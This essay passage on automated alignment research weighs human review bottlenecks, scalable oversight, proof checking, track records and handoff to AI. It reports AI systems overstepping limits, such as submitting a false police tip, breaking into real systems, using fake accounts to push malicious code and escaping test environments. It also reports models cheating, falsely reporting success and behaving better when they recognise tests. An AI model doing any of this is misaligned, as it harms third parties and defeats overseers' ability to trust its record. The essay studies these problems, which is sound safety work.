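Suppose a program needs ten rounds of research, each building on the last. Agents take a week to do each round, and people take four weeks to check it. If the agents wait for each check to finish before starting the next round, the program takes 50 weeks. If they don't wait, and there are enough reviewers to check several rounds at once, it takes 14. Reviewers would then find a fatal flaw in round three only after the agents had built four more rounds on it, but redoing all five rounds would bring the total to 19 weeks.

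Even if the agents needed no time at all, the program would still take four weeks for review, plus another four for each fatal flaw that reviewers found one after another. Continuing before the reviews are finished is safe only while mistakes stay inside the research program. If a developer uses unchecked results to train and release a new model, it may not be able to undo the harm.

Software security already has a backlog of AI results waiting to be checked. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model to search 281 open-source projects and collected 23,019 possible vulnerabilities. By May 22, 2026, outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of them, or about 8%. Anthropic attributed the delay to a shortage of people to check the work.

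Of those 1,900 findings, 1,726 were real. If the 1,900 were a fair sample, we can estimate that about 19,000 of the remaining 21,119 are also real without reading them all. But the reviewers may have started with the most convincing cases. Sampling works well here because each bug is a separate finding, whereas one false assumption in a safety assessment can undermine every other part.

### Hard-to-supervise tasks

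Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, examine what happens when reviewers have time to check but cannot judge reliably. In their model of automated alignment, each generation of AI agents helps people assess whether the next one is scheming, or strategically pursuing a hidden goal.

Bowkis and colleagues are concerned that everyone in the program, human or AI, could produce a convincing assessment that happens to be wrong. They set aside the possibilities that the agents sabotage the program or that nobody finds a way to align the next model. A developer that finds no solution at least knows that it has failed, but a developer misled by a wrong assessment would release the model.

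Research tasks can be placed on a scale from crisp to fuzzy. Proving a theorem is crisp because experts agree on what counts as success, while deciding what a paper implies is fuzzy. A fuzzy task can still be easy to supervise. For example, it is hard to write down a rule for whether a photograph contains a bus, but people can tell by looking. A task is hard to supervise if it has no clear standard of success and human judgment about it is *systematically* flawed. Adding reviewers can average out random errors, but not an error that all of them make.

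Safety assessments depend on such tasks. Somebody has to judge how much an honesty test reveals about behavior in situations too dangerous to create, and how to combine results that may share the same weaknesses. Choosing which lines of research deserve more effort is a similar task. Even work that looks well defined involves these judgments. For example, an agent that searches for misbehavior in a model must decide what to look for and how to interpret an ambiguous record.

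People make most of these decisions today. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to gradually take over inventing the measures of alignment and writing the assessments. Human researchers would eventually resemble a funding agency reviewing the results of its grants. If an agent invented a flawed measure, the flaw would then affect every study that used that measure.

Human researchers also make systematic errors, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why AI's errors may be harder to catch. One is that developers train AI to win human approval more than any human researcher learns to seek it, so the mistakes that remain are likely to be the ones reviewers miss. AI also makes mistakes that people would not think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model under study that it is being tested.

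Agents with the same weights and training data tend to share blind spots. They also produce far more research, which puts reviewers under pressure to read quickly and makes hidden connections between results harder to spot. Aligning a superintelligence may also require arguments that people cannot follow at all.

Adding labor in the form of AI agents can make checking harder, because the agents produce more work to check and, if they are copies, more shared errors. People might come to understand arguments they cannot follow now, but if that takes years of study, calendar time is still the limit.

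None of this shows how often reviewers miss errors. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of attempts, but the developers caught those cases. Bowkis and colleagues propose a better test, in which one team would get an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers and another team would try to find them with AI assistance.

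### Mistakes that nobody can safely test

Scientists have often judged badly, but science has progressed anyway. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through a medium called the ether, despite a lack of evidence. Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905 led physicists to abandon the idea. Researchers correct their errors well in fields where hypotheses are easy to test, and less reliably in psychology, where testing is harder. In alignment, a developer could act on an optimistic assessment and release a dangerous system before anyone discovered the error.

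In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), a note for colleagues at the AI Security Institute, Charlie Griffin writes that researchers often have to choose between direct feedback and safe feedback. For example, giving a new drug to patients shows directly whether it works but may kill them, while testing it in a petri dish is safe but may reveal little about how it would affect patients.

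Developers who want economically useful AI can move between these extremes in small steps. They could train a system to make money with a simulated trading account, then with a real one, then by raising a company's value in any legal way. Each step gives more direct feedback and carries more risk, but a failure would usually cost only money. Developers can eventually answer even a vague question, such as whether an idea for capabilities research is good, by checking whether it raises a benchmark score.

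The direct test of whether a superintelligence is aligned would be to release it and see whether catastrophe follows. The safe alternative is to reward research that looks good to human reviewers, but this encourages the errors they miss. Griffin argues that if alignment remains harder to check than capabilities as AI improves, automated alignment could fail to keep up with capabilities even if the problem is solvable in principle.

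This would be less difficult if models improved gradually, and one commenter on Griffin's note pointed out that AI progress has been rapid but very continuous. Developers might then learn from the failures of models too weak to do irreparable harm, as Anthropic did when it reduced deception and blackmail in 2025. This trial and error works only until the first model that could do such harm, and Griffin agrees that a lot depends on how far lessons from today's models apply to superhuman ones.

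### Ten studies, one flaw

Combining evidence can go wrong even if every study is honest and careful. Suppose ten studies each conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is

0.2^10 ≈ 0.0000001

or about one in ten million. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that all ten rely on the same false assumption, such as a mistaken theory of why AI agents behave as they do. All ten are then wrong at least 5% of the time, about half a million times as often. Each study can still have a 20% chance of being wrong, so nobody would see the difference by examining them one at a time.

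Agents could add a thousand more studies in a day, but if the new studies relied on the same assumption, the chance that all of them were wrong would stay at 5%. One good test of the assumption would help much more. If it exposed a false assumption 80% of the time and never rejected a true one, passing it would lower the chance of a shared flaw from 5% to about 1%.

Researchers have to notice an assumption before they can test it. Safety engineers have proposed using Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams that map how pieces of evidence depend on each other. These help with known connections, but Bowkis and colleagues warn that others will remain unknown, and that the connections can change suddenly when a new model gains an ability that many earlier studies assumed it lacked.

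A developer could avoid part of the problem by having an agent choose a few key studies and basing the assessment on those, but the developer would then be relying on the agent's judgment about which studies matter.

### Helping people judge

Scalable oversight methods use AI to help people supervise work they could not judge alone. Many of these methods break a claim into smaller parts. In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, each of two AI systems can point to a false step in the other's argument, so the judge can check that step instead of the whole argument.

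In theory this saves an enormous amount of time. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how much of a debate a judge must inspect to decide it correctly. For a computation made of *s* simple logical operations, the number of bits is at most

log₂(*s*) + 3

A judge must read about 33 bits to check a computation with a billion operations, and only about 43 to check one a thousand times larger. If alignment research worked like this, human checking would hardly slow it down.

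But the theorem applies to questions with a definite answer, which a judge can settle by inspecting the right detail. Real judges may misread the detail or be misled by the more persuasive debater. Carro, Mester and colleagues tested how well people judge debates in practice in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the safety of "mirror life". Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words, so a judge read at most 600 words. The judges were not experts, and the researchers arranged for about half to begin with a false belief about the general topic.

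The judges chose the correct statement from a pair 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterward. Their accuracy did not improve when they instead questioned a single AI that argued for one answer. Groups that combined their judgments by weighted voting did best, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

These are real gains from a few minutes of reading, but guessing would be right 50% of the time. A developer could not base a safety assessment on judgments that are wrong 35 to 42% of the time. Longer debates and expert judges would presumably improve accuracy.

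Replacing the human judges with AI would save the most time, but the results with AI judges were mixed. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. The models were already right so often there that they had little room to improve. Carro and colleagues also found no significant gain from using groups of AI judges, even as the groups grew.

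Oversight also gets harder as the system being overseen improves. Engels and colleagues compared methods in four games, including debate and a search for hidden backdoors in code. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that in this comparison, debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but every method did worse as the overseen system became stronger.

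Bowkis and colleagues see two further obstacles to safety assessments. Breaking up a fuzzy question produces smaller questions that may also be fuzzy, such as how relevant an experiment on one deliberately misaligned model is to another model. This still helps if people answer the smaller questions more reliably, but nobody knows how often they do in alignment research. The answers are also probabilities that depend on each other, and no existing method combines them satisfactorily. A debate could establish that each of the ten studies is sound on its own without revealing the assumption they share.

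### Proofs that a computer can check

A computer can do most of the checking for precisely stated claims. A proof checker is a small program that rejects any invalid step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this suits AI particularly well, because it doesn't matter if a model invents nonsense when the checker will reject it and the model has to try again.

Machine-checked proofs used to require years of expert work, which made them impractical for most software. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries and found bugs in them that people had missed for years. This is strong evidence that, for some kinds of work, checking can speed up along with the rest of the research.

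The proofs cover a narrow claim. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they establish that programs started from 239 test points will exit normally, without a crash or memory error, on inputs smaller than 64 megabytes. The proofs also assume a simplified model of the processor and operating system. A program proven not to crash can still do something its users don't want.

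Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, expect this limit to matter more as proofs get easier to produce. They work at a company that verifies software, and they report that the hard part is now describing the software accurately and stating the right property to prove. In alignment, such proofs could help with the software around a model, such as the program that confines it during a test. Reviewers could then stop looking for the faults that the proofs rule out. But nobody has a formal statement of what it means for the model itself to be aligned, so the most important part of the assessment still depends on judgment.

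### Training on easier tasks

Developers could also train AI on tasks people can check and hope that it also does good work on tasks they can't. Carlsmith illustrates this with physics problems at three levels of difficulty, where people can grade only the first two. Developers train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, they have some reason to trust it on level 3. If this worked for alignment research, people would not have to check every result, so checking would no longer limit the pace.

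In the weak-to-strong experiment from April, Anthropic tried two methods on new subjects. The better one scored only half as high on code as on mathematics, and nobody could have known this without correct answers to compare with.

Hard-to-supervise tasks have no such answers. Bowkis and colleagues consider an agent that learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will then design new ones well. If the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent learns to predict the wrong thing. Some people expect training on more and more tasks to solve this, and point out that models already write well. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can usually tell good writing from bad, so they could train models on it directly.

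Carlsmith suggests experiments with known answers, as do Bowkis and colleagues. Researchers could give an agent the early records of a project that finished after the agent's training data ends, then check whether its conclusions match the project's findings. They could also ask people from outside a field to judge work that experts can grade. Such tests can show which methods transfer across the gaps people can measure. Trusting a method across larger gaps requires a theory of why it transfers, and developing that theory is again partly conceptual work.

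### Does somebody have to understand the result?

In September 2026 Claude produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, in 11 days. Andrew Wiles's original proof ran to 129 pages and took months to verify. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude's version has 13 million lines. At a thousand lines per working day, a person would need about 52 years to read it. Nobody has to read it, because the theorem's statement fits on one line that people understand, and they have good reason to trust the checker.

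In everyday software too, people are starting to trust results they don't fully understand. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, observes that people only partly understand the programs AI agents write for them, and sees this as one reason for the new interest in formal proof. A safety assessment also ends in a short conclusion, such as that a model is very unlikely to be scheming, but no checker can confirm it. People must therefore either follow the reasoning or trust whoever produced it.

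One commenter on Griffin's note thinks that somebody must be able to understand and verify the whole alignment argument. Even then, that person might be unable to explain it to the governments and company heads who have to act on it. The commenter compares these leaders to the US Army officers who had to take the physicists' word that an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. Different experts could each vouch for one part, with a mathematician checking the proofs and engineers the design, but the commenter "wouldn't bet the world on it". The ten studies illustrate the risk, because every expert could be right about their own part while all of them relied on an assumption that none had examined.

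Those who think trust is enough can answer that people already depend on many things they don't understand. Patients take drugs whose chemistry they couldn't explain because they trust clinical trials and regulators. People might come to trust an AI researcher in a similar way, based on its past performance. The comparison is weakest in the cases that best support Griffin's argument, where there may be no equivalent of testing a drug on a few patients before millions take it.

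If people need to understand the results, the pace of progress depends on how quickly they can learn, and AI can speed that up to some extent. Bowkis and colleagues propose having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies. A second agent would read only those studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original papers, and developers could train the first agent to write studies that make these predictions more accurate. At one paper per working day, a person would need four years to read a thousand papers, but only two weeks to read ten. However, this training would reward the first agent for preserving the original conclusions whether or not they were true, so an error common to all thousand papers could easily remain in the ten.

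## Building a track record before trusting AI researchers

People who can't follow an AI's research might still rely on it because the AI has a good track record. Once developers trusted an AI researcher for this reason, its research would no longer have to wait for human review. But they would first have to build that track record, and parts of the process take calendar time that running more copies of the AI can't shorten.

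### Trusting the work and trusting the decisions

Handoff is the point at which people let AI systems do and judge safety research without checking most of it. In *Types of Handoff to AIs*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, distinguishes two kinds. In a trust handoff, the AI could do serious harm if it chose to, and people rely on it not to. In a decision handoff, AI systems make the decisions in practice, even if a person still formally approves them.

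Small trust handoffs and decision handoffs already happen. A programmer who lets Claude write most of a program trusts it not to plant security holes that the programmer would miss. If the programmer also accepts whatever Claude suggests about how to organize the program, they hand off a small decision. A company makes a very large trust handoff if it asks an AI to design and align its own, more powerful successor. For a large decision handoff, Kokotajlo imagines an AI negotiating a treaty while a human committee approves whatever it proposes. He compares the committee to a child king who has formal authority but whose grand vizier is the person to study to predict what the kingdom will do.

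The two kinds of handoff require different evidence. Before a trust handoff, a developer needs to know that the AI doesn't deceive people or sabotage their work. Before a decision handoff, it also needs to know that the AI has good judgment and wants what the developer wants. A nonprofit's board might be sure that a candidate for chief executive is honest and would obey orders, but still reject them because they would take the organization in the wrong direction. Automated alignment research involves both kinds of handoff. People hand off trust when they accept an agent's experiments without repeating them, and they hand off decisions when they let it choose which dangers to investigate.

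One critic found the idea of a trust handoff vague, because the employees of almost any company could ruin it if they all agreed to, yet nobody says that its shareholders have handed off trust. The critic would rather ask how much oversight there is, and whether power lies with one AI or with several that compete. Another reader pointed out that a president who personally makes every decision, but bases each one on an AI's briefings, has handed over more than it seems. The same would be true of a company that decides whether to release a model based on an AI-written safety assessment.

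### Tests with known answers

In 2025, AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer proposed a way to train and test AI researchers on work that people can't do themselves. In *Training AI to do alignment research*, he responds to an objection he calls "garbage-in, garbage-out", which is that if people grade research they don't understand, the AI learns to repeat their mistakes. Clymer would have people grade how an agent changes its mind, for example whether it responds sensibly to evidence and notices the important uncertainties. The graders would use questions on which they have no strong opinions, such as how student loan policies affect university enrollment.

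Developers would then have to check that the training worked. Clymer suggests withholding everything written after 2020 from an agent's training data, then testing whether the agent predicts later events better than people do and how much of the alignment research from 2020 to 2025 it rediscovers. This saves a lot of calendar time because the answers are already known, whereas developers would have to wait to check forecasts about the real future.

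But the developer would have to train the test agent separately, and it would know much less than the agent the developer wants to trust. One participant in the discussion of Clymer's essay expected such restrictions to cripple an agent for many kinds of research. Without them, the agent could tell whether it was doing original research or answering a question that people already know how to grade. As a partial solution, Greenblatt and Stastny suggest in *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* that developers could test whether an agent reproduces or improves on unpublished conceptual research from organizations such as MIRI and the Center on Long-Term Risk.

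Greenblatt and Stastny describe other tests, including short exams on a narrow skill and traps that give the AI an easy chance to cheat. In others, the AI works on a different, better-understood subject, such as string theory, starting from an early state of the field. Developers could also train several versions of a model with better or worse supervision. If the worse supervision made little difference, they would have some reason to expect good behavior on work that nobody can supervise.

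The most thorough test is a trial run of the handoff itself. Greenblatt and Stastny think a developer could run a trial a fifth as long as the time the AI would have afterward, such as one month before a five-month handoff. At 50 times human speed, the AI would do about four years of work in that month, and the developer would only have to assume that its good behavior lasts five times longer than already observed. Grading the result is harder. People could take many months or even years to check several years' worth of messy conceptual work, which is longer than the handoff itself.

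These tests all rely on the AI not scheming, because a scheming AI would try to pass them. Clymer, Greenblatt and Stastny treat scheming as a separate problem that researchers have to solve by other means.

### Good enough to improve

An AI researcher wouldn't have to be perfect at the time of the handoff. Greenblatt and Stastny hope for what they call a "Basin of Good Deference". AI systems are in this basin if they are aligned, wise and capable enough to make their successors more so. Small faults would then shrink from one generation to the next.

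This would make a chain of AI systems that each align the next much more likely to succeed. In the earlier example, where every step had a 5% risk of failure, the chance that all ten steps would succeed was about 60%. If the risk starts at 5% and halves with each step, that chance rises to about 90%.

Greenblatt and Stastny are fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but they don't know how hard it is to get into. Observing it directly would take several generations of models, each of which has to be trained before it can align the next. The experiment in which Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 covered only one such step.

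Clymer similarly hopes that agents which start out reasonably well aligned will notice when their alignment slips and correct it. A critic answered that even human groups assigned to work on alignment would mostly end up doing something else. People at least have long experience of how other people's goals change, and the critic thought AI systems could drift in many more and stranger ways.

### Three thousand clean trials

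The simplest track record is a count of trials without a failure. Suppose an agent fails each trial with probability *p*, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through *n* of them without failing is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

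The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Three thousand trials without a failure therefore put the failure rate below about 0.1%.

Copies of an AI can build this kind of record very quickly. If each trial takes an hour, 3,000 copies can run 3,000 trials in an hour. That would cost $66,000 at the $22 an hour per copy that Anthropic reported for its automated researchers. Lowering the limit on the failure rate to one in a million takes three million trials, which 100,000 copies could run in 30 hours for $66 million. A developer might well want the lower limit, because an agent that fails 0.1% of the time would fail a thousand times in a million tasks, and in some tasks a single failure could be too many.

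But the formula applies only to situations like those in the test. Suppose the 3,000 trials consist of 100 trials in each of 30 kinds of situation, chosen at random from all the kinds the agent will meet. When we use the formula to predict behavior in a *new* kind of situation, *n* is 30. The agent could still fail in up to 10% of all kinds, and more trials in the same 30 kinds would not lower that figure.

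The number also shrinks if the agent recognizes tests and behaves better in them. If it recognizes 99% of the trials, only 30 of the 3,000 show how it acts when it believes the situation is real, and the limit is again 10%. In practice, the developer wouldn't know which 30.

Agents might also behave differently in groups. An agent that never cheats alone might cheat after seeing a teammate get away with it, and a developer that tested its agents one at a time would miss this. Each trial would have to include the whole network, so 3,000 independent trials of a 256-agent network would take 768,000 agents.

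### Failures that nobody noticed

A clean record may only mean that nobody noticed the failures. If monitoring catches a share *d* of failures, *n* trials with no detected failure imply a true failure rate below about 3/(*d* × *n*). For example, if monitoring catches one failure in ten, 3,000 trials with no detected failure show only that the rate is below about 1%.

Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows how long detection can take. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, and got around restrictions on data or on its own browsing tool. Anthropic judged the impact of these cases to be minimal. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic described most of them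 as "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped.

In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18 it came to a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a made-up witness report. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that Claude's instructions had ruled out logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. Anthropic found the report in its logs 72 days later, on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police learned of it in October and called the delay unacceptable. No detective spent time on the tip because it had gone to spam, but until Anthropic found it, Claude Haiku 4.5's track record looked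 better than it should have.

Another failure went unnoticed for about seven months. It was one of four cybersecurity tests in which Claude models broke into real computer systems. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found the other three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search had left out the transcripts that contained the fourth case, from January 2026. Staff came across them in August while preparing material for METR.

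Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Claude found no other cases as serious as the four. No human team could have read so much, so AI labor can shorten this part of the work. But Claude was reviewing transcripts of Claude models, and it might overlook the same things in them that it overlooks in its own work.

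Outsiders also need to see the record before they can rely on it. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of Anthropic's August risk report on behalf of METR. They had access only to the report, and Anthropic could veto or redact their review, though it removed nothing. They expect future reviews to have different terms.

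### What a test cannot stage

Some failures develop slowly. Suppose a fault appears only after an agent has worked continuously for six months. To show that fewer than 1% of agents develop it, a developer must run 300 agents for six months without a failure. With enough money, the developer can run all 300 at once, but the test still takes six months.

Other situations are too dangerous to stage. Greenblatt and Stastny note that developers can't let an AI build a smarter AI or press a government to change its policy as a test, although the AI might do both after a handoff. There may also be just one moment when an AI has a real chance to take control of its developer's computers. A developer can simulate that moment, but a capable AI may recognize the simulation.

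A good record in staged tests may therefore reveal little about behavior elsewhere. Leike reported that certain kinds of misbehavior, such as blackmail, had been close to zero in tests of Anthropic's models since September 2025. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the test's limits in 9 of 43 runs of a 2026 cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). That is 21%, but with so few runs the true rate could be from about 11 to 35%. AISI had deliberately connected the model to the internet, and the model was running without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases. Its actions affected real people, including a software developer whom it pressed, using fake accounts, to approve malicious code.

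Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes that summer's incidents partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both tendencies in documents published with earlier models. Earlier tests had therefore found the tendencies, but had not shown how the models would behave once they could reach real systems.

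Newer models did better. If one of them got through 43 runs without a violation, the upper limit on its failure rate would be about 7%. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from the newer models noticing that they were being evaluated. If the models noticed, the clean runs would show little about how they behave when they think nobody is watching.

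### A new model and a partly new record

Developers also replace their models quickly. The automated researchers in Anthropic's April 2026 study ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and those in the August study ran on Claude Opus 4.8. If a developer wants six months of experience with a model but releases a better one every four months, its newest model never has a long enough record. The developer could keep using an older model for safety research, and Greenblatt and Stastny favor handing off to the least capable model that can do the job. But the older model's safety research would have to keep up with capabilities research done by newer models.

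Some of an earlier model's track record carries over to a new model if the two are similar. One reader of *Types of Handoff to AIs* quoted Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. The model had done no better than earlier models in the more revealing of two sabotage tests, and Anthropic concluded that the risk of successful sabotage was no higher than with Opus 4.5. This argument relies on a comparison of abilities, so it works only until a new model is noticeably better at sabotage.

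New training can also introduce a fault that the old model didn't have. Suppose a developer is 95% confident that its old model fails less than 0.1% of the time, but thinks there is a 20% chance that the new training introduced such a fault. It is then only 76% confident that the new model fails that rarely. The developer can repeat the 3,000 one-hour trials in an hour, but repeating a six-month trial takes another six months. New training therefore causes the longest delays when it invalidates the parts of the record that took calendar time to build.

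### The risk of waiting

If a developer waits for a long track record, a less careful rival may build more powerful AI first. Greenblatt and Stastny would much prefer more time, and think a rushed handoff carries huge risks. But if a developer can't get more time, they think a rushed handoff to an AI just capable enough for the job is probably the best option left. Kokotajlo gives the example of an arms race on the brink of war, in which leaders might reasonably expect AI to manage the crisis better than they can.

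In an invented example of the tradeoff between the two dangers, a handoff today carries a 30% risk of disaster, and every three months of testing halves that risk. Each month of waiting also carries some risk that a rival causes a disaster. The example assumes that a successful handoff ends the danger from rivals. The table gives the total risk of disaster for two levels of danger from rivals.

| Months of testing | Risk from the handoff | Total risk if rivals add 2% a month | Total risk if rivals add 5% a month |
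|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 15% | 20% | 27% |
| 6 | 7.5% | 18% | 32% |
| 12 | 1.9% | 23% | 47% |

Of these options, six months of testing is best at the lower level of danger and three months at the higher one. A year is too long in both cases, even though it makes the handoff far safer. These results depend on the assumption that the handoff risk halves every three months, and nobody knows how fast testing would reduce it. If the remaining risk came mostly from situations that nobody can stage in a test, further testing would barely reduce it, and a developer would gain little by waiting unless it used the time for other research.

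Greenblatt and Stastny expect testing to be "a huge mess" if developers have only a few months. Testing would depend heavily on human labor and judgment, and AI can't take over much of that work until people are ready to trust it. They think testing would be much easier with a few years, either because AI improved more slowly or because companies and governments agreed to pause. They also warn against delaying the handoff while continuing to build more powerful models, because the models would become harder to align while the preparations made no progress.

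For the same reason, they see little to gain from handing off to a more powerful AI just because it works faster. Suppose people need six months to prepare a handoff, and the AI then does work that would take humans five years. At 20 times human speed that work takes three months, and at 500 times it takes under four days. The faster AI shortens the total from nine months to just over six, nearly all of which is human preparation.

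One of the essay's authors replied to Kokotajlo that people might be right to give up control even when there is a serious chance that the AI systems are scheming, if every alternative is worse. Kokotajlo answered that people shouldn't treat trusting untrustworthy AI systems as reasonable just because somebody will probably do it, but he thought the two of them largely agreed.

A developer can also use AI researchers heavily before trusting them. One participant in the discussion of Clymer's essay thought that agents able to do a week's machine learning work, but with no interesting ideas of their own, could make safety research 5 to 10 times faster. By Amdahl's law, agents would have to take over at least 80% of the work for a fivefold gain and at least 90% for a tenfold one. A critic doubted that such tasks make up that much of the work, because researchers often need to know the details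 of an experiment to learn anything from it. Still, every task that people delegate and then check adds a trial to the record without taking extra calendar time. But the record will mostly cover tasks that are easy to check, where a developer needs trust least.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect most powerful actors to trust AI systems too early but let them make decisions too late. For a while, AI systems might then be able to seize power, while people still held up useful work by insisting on approving it.

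## From research result to changed practice and law

An alignment result protects nobody until a developer uses it, and many results never get past publication. Other researchers have to reproduce the result, and engineers have to build a version that works in the developer's products. Managers must then accept its cost and may write it into company policy. If governments want every developer to do the same, standards bodies have to describe the practice precisely, legislatures pass a law, and regulators enforce it. Some of these steps can overlap.

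### From a paper to a product

In June 2017, Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues published a way to train AI on human feedback and used it to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. People compared pairs of attempts, a separate model learned to predict their choices, and training rewarded the robot for behavior that this model scored highly. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) explains that the language models of 2022 learned from feedback in much the same way. OpenAI made such models the default for its paying developers in January 2022 and released ChatGPT that November.

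Much of the four and a half years between the paper and the first product passed before there was a model worth training with the method. OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020, so adoption took 19 months once a suitable model existed. The method also made the models easier to use, which gave OpenAI a commercial reason to hurry. *What just happened?*, an essay on the field's history, argues that alignment researchers did so much to advance capabilities that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research has lost most of its meaning. If that is right, the speed at which OpenAI adopted human feedback is a poor guide to how quickly companies adopt methods that only make their products safer.

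Probes took even longer to reach practice. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity and can flag, for example, a request for help with a cyberattack. Alain and Bengio introduced the simplest kind in 2016. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google had put probes into Gemini for this purpose by January 2026. Cost was not the obstacle, since the best probes did about as well as a language model doing the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

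Harmful passages were hard to detect in long prompts. If a harmful passage fills 100 of a prompt's 100,000 tokens, a probe that averages its score over all the tokens gives the passage a weight of one thousandth and will probably miss it. Training on long prompts would have cost more than ten times as much, so Kramár and colleagues instead designed probes that use the highest score. They found that errors fell further when a language model judged the roughly 8% of cases where the probe was unsure. Attackers who adapt to the probes can still get past them.

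Engineers often discover such problems only when they try a method on real traffic. For example, one method invented by Anthropic's automated researchers made no measurable difference in the company's production training. But AI can do some of the engineering. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that writes and tests programs, found a probe design that performed better than the older ones.

Anthropic adopted a newer tool much faster. On May 7, 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published their method for translating a model's internal activity into words. Anthropic had already used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing that model. By December 3, such tools were becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, according to Lindsey.

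This was possible because the inventors, the auditors and the people who decided on the release all worked for Anthropic. As a result, the company used the tool before anyone outside could reproduce the method. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed the audit's findings by other methods, and in May they released their code and versions of the tool for popular open models.

Researchers often don't try to reproduce each other's results. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) lists limited independent verification among the habits of mainstream AI research, along with selective sharing of code and data and weak rewards for negative results. It calls for several teams to try to replicate and break each alignment result. How soon that happens depends on whether a second team has the code, the chips and a reason to try. AI agents can supply the labor for replication, but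 they can't give a team a reason to attempt it.

### Accepting the cost

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped from their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that its system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, had it been running. OpenAI researchers had published evidence in March 2025 that reading a model's reasoning catches much more cheating than watching its actions alone. Sixteen months later, the company had still not applied the technique to a test where it was badly needed.

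One incident doesn't show how widely OpenAI used the monitor elsewhere. But *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes that detect sabotage, concludes from recent incidents that leading developers' monitoring is inadequate. It also argues that cost is a weak excuse, since probes perform nearly as well as the best available monitoring at a fraction of the cost.

False alarms could be a problem in practice, according to the same study, and Anthropic's figures suggest how large the problem could be. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, and that people read about 50 of them. A new probe that wrongly flagged one harmless transcript in a thousand would add 50,000 to 100,000 flags a week. Running the probe would take very little compute, but somebody would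 have to find a way to sort the flags.

Other safety work needs a lot of computing power. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models a company that uses 50% of its computing power for capabilities research, 45% for customers and 5% for safety. To double the safety share, the company must cut computing power for customers by 11% or for capabilities research by 10%. New capabilities arrive on schedule if it takes the computing power from customers, but later if it takes it from capabilities research. The model caps this delay at 12 months because a rival could then overtake the company.

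Human approval also takes up a larger share of the total time as everything else speeds up. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that Claude's sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. Without that wait, they would be five times as fast. A company in a race therefore has a strong reason to remove human steps, including those safety researchers want it to keep.

### Written company policy

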